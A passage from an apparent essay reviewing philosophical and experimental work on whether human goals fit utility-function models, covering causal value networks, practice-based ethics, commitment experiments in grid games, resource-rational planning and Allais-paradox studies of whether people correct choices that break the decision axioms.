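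He proposes a network that represents what Miriam thinks causes what. The value of an outcome o is whatever value it has in itself, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes she cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

In the simple version of the formula, the impact of o on x comes to:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x given o) − P(x given not o)]

If Miriam values staying free of flu at 100 and catching it at 0, and thinks the vaccine raises her chance of staying well from 85% to 95%, then vaccination is worth 100 × 0.10 = 10 to her. If she learns she is already immune, both chances become 100% and the vaccination's value falls to 0. A modeller who had recorded only that vaccination is worth 10 would not know to change the number.

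The defender can answer that nobody meant the list to be used alone. A utility for being free of flu, combined with Miriam's beliefs, already implies a value for the vaccine. De Font-Reaulx himself says that Jeffrey and Bolker's decision theory, which Demski also drew on, can represent her reasoning. His objection succeeds against utilities considered without the beliefs behind them, and he proposes a richer model that still uses numbers.

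The formula also covers only the causal meaning of "because". Miriam thinks the vaccine will cause her to stay well. But for the woman who teaches reading, a good lesson is itself a way of doing good, not something she thinks will cause her to do good later. Similarly, the white wine is one of the things that go well together at the dinner, not the cause of their going well together.

### Doing mathematics mathematically

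Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, centers on this second relation. He argues that rational people fit their actions to *practices*, such as mathematics, friendship, craft and athletics, rather than directing them at final goals. A practice is a network of actions, dispositions, resources and standards for judging actions that together maintain and develop it. He takes the term from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre.

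Grietzer's main example is the mathematician Terry Tao's account of good mathematics. Mathematicians admire elegant proofs, clear explanations and strong theorems. According to Tao, the best work also belongs to a larger story, because it builds on earlier achievements and leads to new ones. Mathematicians sometimes sense that a piece of work is "on to something", though Tao finds this sense hard to define. What counts as good depends on the state of the field, and mathematicians keep debating it. On Grietzer's reading, good work helps bring about more good work and improves people's understanding of what good work is. A mathematician therefore learns much of the standard by doing mathematics and couldn't have written it down beforehand.

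Grietzer sums up this way of acting as "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing it well, and a kind person promotes kindness kindly. A scientist who only wanted as many people as possible to believe the truth might try bribery, threats or fraud. Grietzer thinks science works better when scientists try to influence its future mainly through good research, because the rest of the field can then sort sound ideas from mistaken ones.

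He uses practices to explain why some comparisons seem senseless. If Aristotle's achievements are the greatest in philosophy, should we fill the universe with separate copies of classical Greek philosophy? Someone who treated philosophical excellence as a quantity to maximise would need to answer that question, but a philosopher trying to write a good paper would not.

The father whose daughter took up football fits this account well. He learned to value loyalty to a team by joining in with people who already valued it, so the new standard didn't have to be part of his earlier preferences. But practices don't settle whether a family should take up football or music. When Grietzer asks how to share scarce resources between practices, his best answer is to do it carefully, kindly, honestly and so on. That rules out some ways of choosing, but it still leaves open which practice to choose.

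### A formula for kindness

Grietzer treats kindness and honesty as practices too, ones that apply to everything a person does. He then gives a rule for them as the sum of two utility functions:

U(a) = f(how kind action a is) + g(how kind the person's later actions will be, given a)

Both functions have an upper limit, and g's is lower. Suppose f ranges from 0 to 10 and g from 0 to 3. A woman could take a job evicting poor tenants and spend her earnings on decades of generosity, which scores 1 + 3 = 4. Visiting a sick friend scores 9 + 1 = 10. Spending part of the visit learning from the nurse how to look after him scores 8 + 3 = 11, so she gives up a little kindness now to be kinder later. But no amount of later generosity could make up for the evictions, because g adds at most 3.

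A person who maximised the kindness of her whole life might well take the job. Grietzer's rule works best when acting kindly is also a good way to bring about more kindness, which he thinks is usually true. He admits exceptions, even in mathematics. If a billionaire promised the field $100 billion on condition that the mathematician Jacob Lurie did some long division by hand, doing it would be the best thing Lurie could do for mathematics, even though it would not be good mathematics.

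Grietzer had given the same rule in an earlier post, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, where a commenter objected that it was probably circular. Grietzer replied by pointing to the two functions. The rule isn't circular if one already has a way to rate actions for kindness, but that rating has to come from somewhere other than the rule. It can't come just from kind acts encouraging more kind acts, because Grietzer concedes that some bad ways of acting also spread themselves, as gossiping does.

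### Learning to plan from other people

People may learn to plan in the same way that they learn what good mathematics is. On the strongest version of this idea, humans plan for the distant future using separate habits picked up from others, rather than a general ability to plan. They follow these habits partly because the habits suit the sort of person they want to be. For example, a teenager compares universities because that is what people around her do at her age.

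The argument for this is that trial and error works badly when results come late. If a cake arrives a week after someone orders it, she can't tell from the taste alone which of the hundreds of things she did that week produced it. Copying people whose habits already work avoids this problem. The copied habits would look goal-directed because people tend to copy those who succeed.

But people can learn some planning by themselves. Someone alone with a pack of cards and the rules of solitaire would get better at the game. People also combine familiar steps in new ways. A student who wants to move abroad might work backwards from her travel dates to the day she needs a visa, and from there to the day she has to ask her supervisor about graduating. She may have learned about visas and deadlines from others, but nobody showed her that plan.

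The case for the strong version rests mostly on introspection and everyday examples. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that people take many of their aims and methods from those around them and adjust the methods when they get quick feedback. The woman who wants to do good, for example, may have thought of teaching because she knew a teacher, but that doesn't show she is only imitating one.

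### A 30% chance of the cathedral

All these accounts have trouble with risk. Suppose an architect can choose a bold design with a 30% chance of becoming the cathedral he imagined and a 70% chance of ending in ruin, or a safe design that is certain to produce a merely good cathedral. If the imagined cathedral has a value of 1, the ruin 0 and the good cathedral g, he should choose the safe design when g is above 0.3 and the bold one when it is below. He therefore needs to know how g compares with 0.3, and his picture of the ideal cathedral doesn't include a value for g, as a utility function would.

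Measuring how far each result falls short of the ideal still doesn't settle which design he should choose. The good cathedral might be at a distance of 4 from the ideal and the ruin at 10. If utility is minus the distance, the bold design has an expected utility of 0.7 × −10 = −7 and the safe one −4, so he should play safe. If utility is 1/(1 + distance), the bold design has an expected utility of about 0.36 and the safe one 0.2, so he should take the risk. Both formulas rank the three results in the same order, with results closer to the ideal ranked higher.

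A sufficiently complete goal-model would answer the question, however. Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) shows that maximising expected utility is equivalent to making the world easier to describe under a particular model, which gives more probable states shorter descriptions. Suppose the architect's goal-model gives probabilities of 1/2 to the imagined cathedral, 1/4 to the good one and 1/64 to the ruin, with the rest going to other buildings. Their descriptions then take 1, 2 and 6 bits. The bold design averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.5 bits and the safe one takes 2, so he should choose the safe one. If the good cathedral had a probability of only 1/32, its description would take 5 bits and he should choose the bold design. The architect's ideal does not settle the choice because it is only part of such a model.

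Ngo thinks that whether to take an X% chance of one cathedral or a Y% chance of another is the wrong question, and that great artists are great partly because they won't compromise. But refusing to compromise also answers that question. An architect who would choose the bold design whether its chance of success was 30%, 3% or 0.03% must value a good cathedral hardly more than a ruin. If he would switch to the safe design as the chance fell, the point at which he switched would show roughly what g is.

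A more convincing reply is that the architect has no settled answer. Like the man choosing between cocoa and the lottery, he may have only a range for g, say from 0.2 to 0.5, and so no preference at 30%. A utility function that set g at 0.35 would add a preference that his goal doesn't contain. In that case, the ideal without the number may describe him more accurately.

He still has to build something. His practice may raise considerations that his picture of the finished building doesn't, such as whether a collapse would endanger the masons or whether the town could afford to start again. These considerations might decide the matter before he needs a number. If they don't, he is in the same position as the woman with two job offers.

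Most of these writers want different formal models rather than none. De Font-Reaulx uses a network of causes, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues a three-stage procedure, and Grietzer a pair of utility functions. Even Grietzer, who says that rational people don't have goals, grants in a note that one may still describe them as maximising expected utility, though with an "unnatural-looking" function. The models are much less able to explain how a standard changes. Grietzer describes mathematicians revising their idea of good mathematics as they work, but his formula for kindness starts with a rating of each action and has no step for revising that rating.

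## Do plans shape what people want, or only save them thought?

Suppose the woman who wants to do good has signed up to teach reading on Tuesday evenings, and a care home then asks her to help at the same time. She says she is busy and gives it no more thought. She may only be saving herself the trouble of comparing the two. Or her decision to teach may have changed what she wants, so that an evening of teaching now matters more to her than an equally useful evening at the care home.

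If plans only save thought, a utility function can explain them with one addition. The woman maximises:

expected utility of what she does − cost of working out what to do

Suppose a woman has signed up to teach, but the care home would be better by 3, judged by what she wanted before she signed up. To learn this, she would have to spend an evening on the phone, which she counts as a loss of 5. She does well not to ask, and a modeller can describe her goal without mentioning her plan. The two accounts differ when she can find out without any effort, for example because a friend who knows both places tells her. She will then switch if her plan was only saving her thought, but she may still prefer to teach if the plan has become part of her goal. Bratman's theory is compatible with both accounts, because he thinks commitments restrict what people deliberate about and defends them as a help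 to people with limited time.

### Two restaurants, equally far away

In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) looked for commitment in a simple computer game. Players steered a hungry character across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants. The instructions asked them to arrive in as few steps as possible, promised a bonus for efficiency and never mentioned intentions. The researchers had a Markov decision process play the same game. It received the same reward at either restaurant and took the action with the highest expected total reward, except for a little randomness added to imitate human error.

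In the first experiment, 50 students played ten rounds, each starting at the same distance from both restaurants. They knew that every step had a 10% chance of going wrong and leaving the character on a neighbouring square. In the last round, as soon as a player moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the game deliberately pushed the character one square the opposite way. The chosen restaurant was now two steps further away than the other, yet 35 of the 50 players still went there. The reward-maximising model never did so in 50 runs. On a scale of association from 0 to 1, the difference between people and model was 0.73. No player reported noticing anything odd about the last round.

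A few of the random accidents in earlier rounds had similar effects. When an accident left the two restaurants equally far away, players stuck with their original choice in 30 of 41 cases, and the model did so in 26 of 52. When an accident left the original restaurant further away, players stuck with it in 12 of 14 cases, and the model did so in none of 10. Cheng and colleagues call this tendency *goal perseverance*.

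The second experiment added barriers that formed a fork in the path. Both branches were equally short, but one led to a single restaurant and the other still allowed the player to reach either. The model had no preference between them. The choices of 20 students depended on how far they had already travelled:

| Steps before the fork | Choices of the single-restaurant branch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43% |
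| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 6 | 80% |

The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable from 50%, but the pattern was clearer in an online replication with 31 people. They took the single-restaurant branch 34% of the time when the fork came at the start and 64% of the time when it came after four steps, so they tended to keep their options open at first and close them later. Another 30 people saw the same barriers with the restaurants moved slightly, so that both branches led to both restaurants. They chose each branch about equally often, which makes it unlikely that people just liked the look of one branch. The researchers call the later preference *self-binding*, after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

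In the third experiment, 20 students ate dots in a game like Pac-Man. The screen always showed two dots, with a new one appearing whenever a player ate one. When the old dot and the new one were equally far away, players chose the old one about 57% of the time (odds of 1.34 to 1). They also set off towards it sooner, after an average of 353 milliseconds, compared with 405 for the new one. The researchers call this *temporal leap*, because players seem to have picked their next target before reaching the current one.

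The leap is a small one. In the curve the researchers fitted to all the choices, the log-odds of going for the old dot are:

0.47 + 0.56 × (number of steps by which the old dot is closer)

This equals zero when the old dot is about 0.84 steps further away. The typical player would therefore walk less than one extra step for a dot he had only planned to eat next, whereas most players in the first experiment walked two extra steps to a restaurant they had already turned towards.

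An earlier conference version, *Intention beyond Desire* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2021), listed four signatures of commitment: disruption resistance, exclusiveness, deliberation and temporal leap. The first two became goal perseverance and self-binding. "Deliberation" meant that commitment emerges gradually, which the 2023 paper reports as part of self-binding. The shorter list seems better, since the rise in the table shows how self-binding develops and is hardly a separate signature.

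### A rival that thinks for free

Unlike any player, the reward-maximising model works out the best action for every square in advance, so it needs no new planning after an accident. The results are therefore evidence against a utility function that treats thinking as effortless, but much weaker evidence against one that includes the effort of thinking. If making a new plan is as unpleasant to a player as walking three extra steps, the player does best to carry on to the original restaurant, because that adds only two steps.

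Cheng and colleagues take this explanation seriously. It accounts for the old dots and the restaurants, and it may account for the fork, since a player on the single-restaurant branch has only one destination to think about. But they also see problems with it. Some of the grids had no barriers, so replanning on them can't have been hard. At the fork, working out which branch leads where probably takes more thought than picking one at random. And if having one destination saves effort, people should want it from the start, yet they initially avoided it.

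Someone who thinks plans only save people thought could answer the last point by saying that choosing a restaurant also takes effort, so players put it off as long as they can. That is plausible, but then one kind of effort explains why people postpone the choice and another explains why they stick to it. An account with both could fit almost any pattern unless somebody measures the two separately.

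### Subgoals as a way to save effort

Psychologists have developed more detailed accounts of how people save thought in other tasks. In these accounts, which they call *resource-rational*, people make good use of limited time, memory and attention.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, apply it to subgoals. In their example, someone leaving work has to post a letter but seldom walks from work to the post office. She might plan the route from scratch, or she might first head for a café she knows and go on from there. The value of heading for a subgoal is:

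− (steps to reach it) − (time spent planning how to reach it)

The value of a route is the sum of these values over its stages. The best set of subgoals for a town is the one that gives the highest average route value over all the trips a person might make in it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct route takes 10 minutes to walk and 8 to plan, for a total of −18. The route through the café takes 12 minutes to walk and 3 to plan, for a total of −15, so she goes by the café. If her phone plans routes instantly, the direct route totals −10 and the café route −12, so she walks straight to the post office. The café was useful to her only while planning took time, and she never wanted to be there for its own sake.

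Correa and colleagues used a model that accounts for the effort of planning to compute the best subgoals for 11,117 small networks of linked places, then asked 806 people about 30 of the networks. The model fitted people's answers better than two rival theories that ignore this effort. A simple rule of choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes fitted best, and Correa and colleagues argue that it approximates their model's answers with little computation. So people seem to pick subgoals that save planning, though the study gives little reason to think that they calculate how much planning they save. *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022) supports the general approach with a mouse-tracking study of how people plan ahead.

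People also save effort by leaving things out of their picture of a task. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that a good picture, or *construal*, maximises:

utility of acting on the picture − number of details in it

For example, someone crossing a maze should keep an obstacle in mind if overlooking it would add six steps to her route, and ignore one in a corner she will never visit. In the first experiment, 161 people each crossed twelve mazes with seven obstacles apiece and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model predicted fairly well which of the 84 obstacles people would notice. The effect size was 0.52, and psychologists conventionally call 0.5 large.

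To test whether people just notice whatever is near their path, Ho and colleagues built mazes in which some obstacles mattered a great deal for choosing the route but lay far from it. After each maze, they showed the 78 participants two obstacles and asked which one had been in it. They then predicted the answers from their own model and ten alternatives together, including visual cues and other theories of planning. Removing their model worsened the fit more than removing any of the alternatives.

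*Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (2023) adds a penalty for switching from one simplified picture to another. It aims to explain why people who plan flexibly can also get stuck, as when someone fails to see a new use for a familiar object. In two online studies, participants could choose between different families of simplified pictures, and the paper attributes their rigidity to avoiding both complexity and switching.

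The effort of switching could produce goal perseverance without any change in what the player wants. Once he turns towards one restaurant, he can stop keeping track of the other. After the accident, he may not notice that the other is now closer, or he may notice but not think it worth replanning to save two steps.

However, none of these experiments could have found a plan that changed what someone wanted. Ho and colleagues assume that the simplified task has the same utility function as the full one, and the experimenter gave every participant a goal. Every obstacle that people overlooked in the mazes was like the delivery service missing from the shopper's menu, not like the missing theft, because people would have wanted to know about the obstacle if it mattered.

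### Time to think again

If goal perseverance comes from the effort of replanning, it should weaken when players have time to replan. In the workshop paper *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues repeated the restaurant game with a pause after every accident. With no pause, 70% of players had kept to the original restaurant. With a pause of either two or five seconds, 30% did.

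This is the best evidence in these studies that people persist to save thought, since a pause of a couple of seconds removed more than half the effect. The two pauses had equal results, which suggests that the remaining players had some other reason for continuing, because the longer pause should have helped anyone who only needed more time. But each figure comes from just 20 people, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, and data collection is still under way.

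Besides giving people time, the pause interrupted the rhythm of their key presses and made them look at the board afresh, because the screen went blank except for a request to wait. Some players in the original game may have kept going towards the same restaurant mainly because they were already pressing the keys that led there. And some of those who persisted after the pause may not have seen that the other restaurant was closer, since they had to judge a difference of two steps by eye.

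An experiment by Chu and Schulz, which Cheng and colleagues cite, made switching much easier. Adults and children aged four to six looked at cartoons and chose between two good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one. The deed they had chosen then turned out to be harder than the other, but most people still stuck with it. Switching kittens takes little thought, so their persistence is harder to explain as a way to save effort. But choosing a kitten to help is a little like making it a promise, so people may be less willing to abandon that choice than a choice of restaurant.

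### Someone else in the room

People also stick to their plans more when they have company. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues ran the restaurant game with groups of 50 people in four settings for a 2025 follow-up, *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*. Of those who played alone in a room, 56% kept to the original restaurant after the planned accident. The figure was 92% for people who shared the board with another person, 88% for people who shared it with a program they believed was a person, and 86% for people who played while a stranger sat behind them reading a book.

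In the nine ordinary rounds, people took about half a step more than necessary whether or not the reader was there, so the reader didn't make them worse at the game in general. This is evidence against the possibility that the reader made replanning harder by distracting them. Players who shared a board did take more unnecessary steps in ordinary rounds, apparently because they were watching each other. They went to different restaurants about two thirds of the time, although the researchers had told them it didn't matter if they chose the same one.

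The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. The earlier workshop paper also found that 86% of an observed group persisted, but 70% of its solitary players did too, and the difference was borderline statistically significant. Among all 100 people who played alone in the 2023 and 2025 studies, 63% persisted, which still leaves a gap of 23 percentage points.

The wish to look like someone who finishes what they start can explain at most part of goal perseverance, since most solitary players showed it too. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self*, suggest that people who are alone behave as though an imagined audience, or "social inner eye", were present. On their account, people first learned to commit in front of partners who relied on them, then applied the habit to private plans. Children's development fits that order.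 According to studies that Cheng and colleagues review, children make joint commitments from about three. They commit to goals of their own in games like this one only at around six.

The inner eye would explain the fork neatly. Imagine an observer who starts out thinking that the player is equally likely to want either restaurant. Suppose someone who wants restaurant A takes the branch that leads only to A half the time, and someone who wants B takes it by mistake one time in fifty. If the player takes that branch, the observer's probability for A rises to:

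0.5 / (0.5 + 0.02) ≈ 0.96

If the player takes the other branch, the observer's best guess is B, with a probability of only about two thirds. A player who has already chosen A can make the choice obvious by taking the A-only branch, but one who hasn't chosen yet has a reason to avoid that branch.

When Cheng and colleagues ran a program of this kind on the games in the 2023 study, it did identify people's destinations sooner than the reward-maximising model's. But anyone who heads straight for one place is easy to read, whether or not they are trying to be. The evidence on when people commit is also mixed. The 2024 abstract reports that an outside observer made people commit sooner, while the 2025 study found no difference in timing between people who played alone and those whose moves were being read. The 2023 paper states that its experiments weren't designed to test the idea.

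If self-presentation is the cause, a utility function can include it, but we would then have to give up the claim that plans only save thought. A person who values being seen to carry out her plans, even if only by herself, cares about what she set out to do as well as where she ends up. Her plan then helps determine how good an outcome is for her. This would change what she wants, though in a rather general way, since it would attach her to any plan she had adopted, good or bad.

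### An experiment with nothing left to work out

A better test would remove the effort of replanning. After the accident, the game could draw the shortest route to each restaurant, show its length, and let the player send the character along either one with a single key. Players wouldn't have to compare distances by eye or work out a path, and the pause would break any rhythm in their key presses. If people were only saving thought, almost everyone should take the shorter route. If a fair number still chose the longer one in private, their plan would have changed what they were trying to achieve.

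Cheng and colleagues suggest measuring how commitment varies with task difficulty, which would also help separate the two explanations. Researchers could keep the detour at two steps and add barriers that make a new route harder to find. If people stick to a plan to save thought, more of them should persist when the barriers are added. A wish to finish what they started gives no reason to expect that increase.

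We would learn little about goals like doing good from even a clear result, because in the games both restaurants are equally desirable, arrival is unmistakable and a round takes seconds. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, point out that everyday goals are coarse-grained, depend on context and change over time, in an environment that keeps producing possibilities nobody had considered. Researchers have begun to use richer tasks. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the model of simplified pictures from small mazes to driving, where a person who wants to overtake has to decide which other cars to keep in mind, but the driver's goal is still fixed.

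The games also leave out the most ordinary way plans change people. Suppose the woman was only saving thought when she turned down the care home. After a year of Tuesdays, she knows her pupils, is proud of how they read and has become good at teaching. If the friend now tells her that the care home would have been better by 3, she may reasonably answer that it wouldn't be better now. Her plan saved her an evening on the phone, but following it for a year also changed what she cares about. A player spends only a few seconds on the way to a restaurant, which is too short for that kind of change.

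To study this, researchers would have to follow people for much longer. They could find volunteers who have no preference between two placements, assign each one by coin toss, and a year later offer everyone a free choice between the two, with good information about both. If the assignment had only saved the volunteers a decision, they would be about as likely to switch as to stay. If most wanted to stay, the researchers would still have to find out why. Some would probably stay because they were used to the place and good at the work, which a utility function can describe as a change in their circumstances. Others might say they now understood what was worth doing there and hadn't at the time of the coin toss.

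## Do people treat their own inconsistencies as mistakes?

A person who sticks to her plans to save thought will sometimes make inconsistent choices. If she changes them when somebody points this out, she already holds coherence as a standard, and a coherent model can describe what she is aiming at even where her choices fall short. If she understands the inconsistency and stands by her choices, a modeller who fits a coherent utility function to them has replaced her goals with others. Researchers have mostly studied this question using choices between gambles, starting with two that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s.

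### The Allais choices

Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. She first chooses between options A and B, and then, as a separate matter, between C and D. A common modern version has these prizes:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
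| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, which makes them rich for certain, and then D, because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, these choices require:

A over B: u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.89·u($1m)
D over C: 0.10·u($5m) > 0.11·u($1m)

Subtracting 0.89·u($1m) from both sides of the first line leaves 0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m), which contradicts the second. So no utility function over amounts of money fits both choices.

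They break the independence axiom. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option she takes, so under independence she can ignore them. On the remaining tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so she should choose either A and C or B and D.

At a meeting in Paris in 1952, Allais presented choices of this kind to Leonard Savage, whose theorem relies on a version of independence called the sure-thing principle. Savage's answers violated the principle. He then reconsidered, changed them, and later wrote that he had "corrected an error".

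Allais thought there was no error to correct. Somebody who takes B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain $1 million, whereas somebody who takes D and wins nothing would almost certainly have won nothing with C either. If regret over giving up the certain $1 million counts as part of the outcome, a utility function can fit both choices. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 10, $5 million has a utility of 12, and the regret lowers utility by r. D then has an expected utility of 1.2, compared with 1.1 for C, and A beats B if r is above 10. Maurice similarly counted a cowardly evening at home as a separate outcome.

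The paradox therefore doesn't refute the axioms by itself, and *On rereading Savage* (2021) uses it to clarify what they imply rather than to dismiss them. Broome would ask whether the regret is a good reason to choose differently. Experimenters have tested whether people themselves think so once they see the conflict.

### Arguments on both sides

In "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices like Allais's. Those who broke the axiom then read an argument for obeying it, those who obeyed it read an argument for breaking it, and everyone chose again. Breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern.

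*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that larger experiments have since confirmed this result. One had 147 participants and paid real money. Sixty people broke the axiom at first and 61 broke it after reading the arguments, but many of them were different people. Of the first 60, 32 switched to Savage's position. Of the 87 who had obeyed the axiom, 33 now broke it, 31 of them in the way Allais defended.

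Showing people only Savage's argument would have reduced violations from 60 to 28, and the experimenters might have concluded that most violations were mistakes. Showing only Allais's argument would have increased violations to 93. Participants didn't simply do as they were told, since 53% took Savage's advice and only 36% took Allais's. In a related experiment, people who read both arguments switched about as often as people who read only the argument against their own choice. It seems more likely that many people have no firm view about such gambles until someone gives them a reason.

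### Endorsing a rule before choosing

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to get the standard for a mistake from the participants themselves. They asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, about six rules for choosing between gambles, which were shown as coloured circles. For transitivity, a participant who had chosen A over B and B over C could let the computer apply the rule and pick A over C for her, or make the last choice herself. Participants were also offered the opposite of each rule, which here meant picking C over A. Any of these decisions could determine a participant's pay, so endorsing a rule she disliked could cost her money.

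People endorsed the standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposite rules about 11% of the time. They then made 33 choices between gambles that the researchers had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules. Endorsing a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. They broke rules they had endorsed 30% of the time and rules they hadn't endorsed 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance.

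Finally, each participant saw every case in which her choices conflicted with a rule she had endorsed. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing:

| Rule | Changed choices | Dropped rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same pair returns | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Keep the same choice when a rejected option disappears | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
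| Branch independence | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The six opposite rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, people did both or changed their choices but still broke the rule. Branch independence, the part of independence that the Allais choices violate, requires that a choice between two gambles stay the same when a prize they share is replaced with another, as in the last column of Allais's tickets. Dominance requires choosing one gamble over another if, for any amount of money, it gives at least as good a chance of winning more than that amount, and for some amounts a better chance.

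Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person later changes the choice to fit the rule. By that measure, almost half of the 468 violations were mistakes. One participant said the choices that broke the rule had been the most troubling to make and changed them all to fit it, which is how Savage described his own case.

The 37% of conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret. Some participants may have thought that a rule could be right in general but wrong for a particular gamble. Others were probably tired. In a version that charged people $1 for making a choice themselves, the share of conflicts they left alone rose from 33% at the first opportunity to revise to 65% at the last.

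### Which corrections hold up

The result for independence, the axiom at issue between Savage and Allais, is weaker than the average for the six rules suggests. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence again online with 500 people. When participants had endorsed the axiom and then broken it, they changed their choices to fit it in 31% of cases and dropped it in 24%. For the opposite rule, which was designed to be unappealing, the figures were 31% and 22%, so people were as willing to adjust their choices to that rule as to independence.

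Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time, allowing for each participant having made many choices. People corrected violations of a standard rule clearly more often than violations of its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the rule about rejected options.

The researchers conclude that people who violate independence are mostly rejecting it. But they also suggest that rules involving mixtures of gambles are too complex for people to notice when they break them. Both explanations fit the data, but someone who hasn't noticed breaking a rule hasn't rejected it. The lack of a clear difference also doesn't show that the other violations were deliberate. Participants corrected 79% of their violations of the simplest rule, which is to choose the same way twice, but the researchers had only seven violations of the opposite rule for comparison.

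In a new online experiment with 451 Americans, Bayle and colleagues tested the rule about rejected options, one of the two rules that people seem to accept. People who had endorsed the rule and broken it corrected only 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The original result held up, but the effect was much smaller than in the laboratory, where the same calculation gives about 71% and 17%.

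### Gambles with a reason to break the rule

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the 2022 design favoured the axioms. Next to a silly rule, a sensible one looks even better, and people who rejected a rule at the start never got the chance to confirm that they meant to break it. Herweg and colleagues left out the opposite rules, called the rest "choice assistants", and let everyone revisit all their choices. They also used gambles in which a person might have a reason to break the rule, such as these three:

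| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Second | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Third | €9 | €9 | €9 |

A single draw determines the column. Someone who hates regret may choose the second gamble over the first, to avoid getting €5 when she could have had €14. She may choose the third over the second, to avoid getting €3 instead of €9. But she may choose the first over the third, because getting €9 when she could have had €24 would be worse still. Her preferences form a cycle, like those of the woman with the theatre tickets, but she can give a reason for each step.

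The main experiment had 237 participants in Bonn. Endorsement of the rules ranged from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About a quarter of the cases fit either definition, and 70% of those were intentional. The intentional share was 73% for transitivity and 91% for branch independence.

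This way of counting also has a bias. In most of the intentional cases, the person had rejected the rule at the start and never changed her mind. Someone who hadn't understood the rule, or who just wanted to go home, would be counted the same way. When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had endorsed a rule at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, to below half for transitivity.

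### How much of the consistency comes from the prompt

Telling people that their choices break a rule may itself lead them to change those choices. The 2022 laboratory experiment gives a rough measure of this effect because it also tested opposite rules, and a person who changes her choices to fit one of those is probably responding to the prompt. People changed their choices to fit transitivity in 66% of 41 cases and to fit its opposite in none of 22, so prompting alone can't explain the transitivity corrections. For independence, the figures were 34% of 96 cases and 24% of 29, so prompting could explain most of the corrections.

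A correction that follows a prompt can still be genuine. The shopper who hears about the delivery service from a friend is glad to change his plans. A better sign of a real correction is that it lasts after the prompt is gone. But each of these experiments was a single session of at most about 90 minutes, so the researchers couldn't check whether people repeated the mistake the following week.

The philosopher Philippe Mongin (2019) proposed being more selective about whose corrections count. He argues that experimenters should collect people's reflective judgements as well as their choices, and use them to identify a group of rational subjects. If those subjects endorse a rule, their endorsement is a kind of evidence for it that ordinary choices can't provide.

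Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study allows a crude version of this test. Its participants also answered ten puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. When their choices conflicted with the independence axiom, people with below-average scores changed their choices in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%. People with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% of cases and dropped the axiom in 30%. The puzzles are a poor substitute for the judgements Mongin had in mind, but these results don't support Savage, because the people who were better at catching their own errors were about as likely to give up the axiom as their choices.

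### Testing for gaps

All these experiments made people pick one of the options, so they can't test completeness. Nielsen and Rehbeck say their design also can't detect indifference or a preference for randomising.

To look for gaps in a person's preferences, an experimenter has to offer a third option, such as a coin toss between the other two. For the man who can't always rank a cup of cocoa against a lottery between coffee and tea, the experimenter could raise the chance of tea from 0% to 100% in small steps and let him choose the cocoa, the lottery or the coin toss at each step. If he maximises expected utility, he will accept the toss at one step at most. If he has a gap, he may accept it at several steps in a row, and the range of those steps measures the gap.

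He might also accept the toss because he likes tossing coins, as the father with one spare ticket did. The experimenter could check by charging him a penny for each toss. If he pays every time, he evidently wants the toss itself, since a gap in his preferences would give him no more reason to pay than to refuse.

The experimenter could instead let people pay to put off the choice or to keep both options open. Payment would suggest a gap in their preferences only if they expected to learn nothing useful before deciding. In that case, someone who is indifferent gains nothing by waiting, but a person with complete preferences will pay to wait if she expects to learn something. An experimenter can largely avoid this problem with cocoa by arranging for there to be nothing left to learn, but it is serious with the two job offers, because the woman could always visit the care home again.

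### From gambles to careers and friendships

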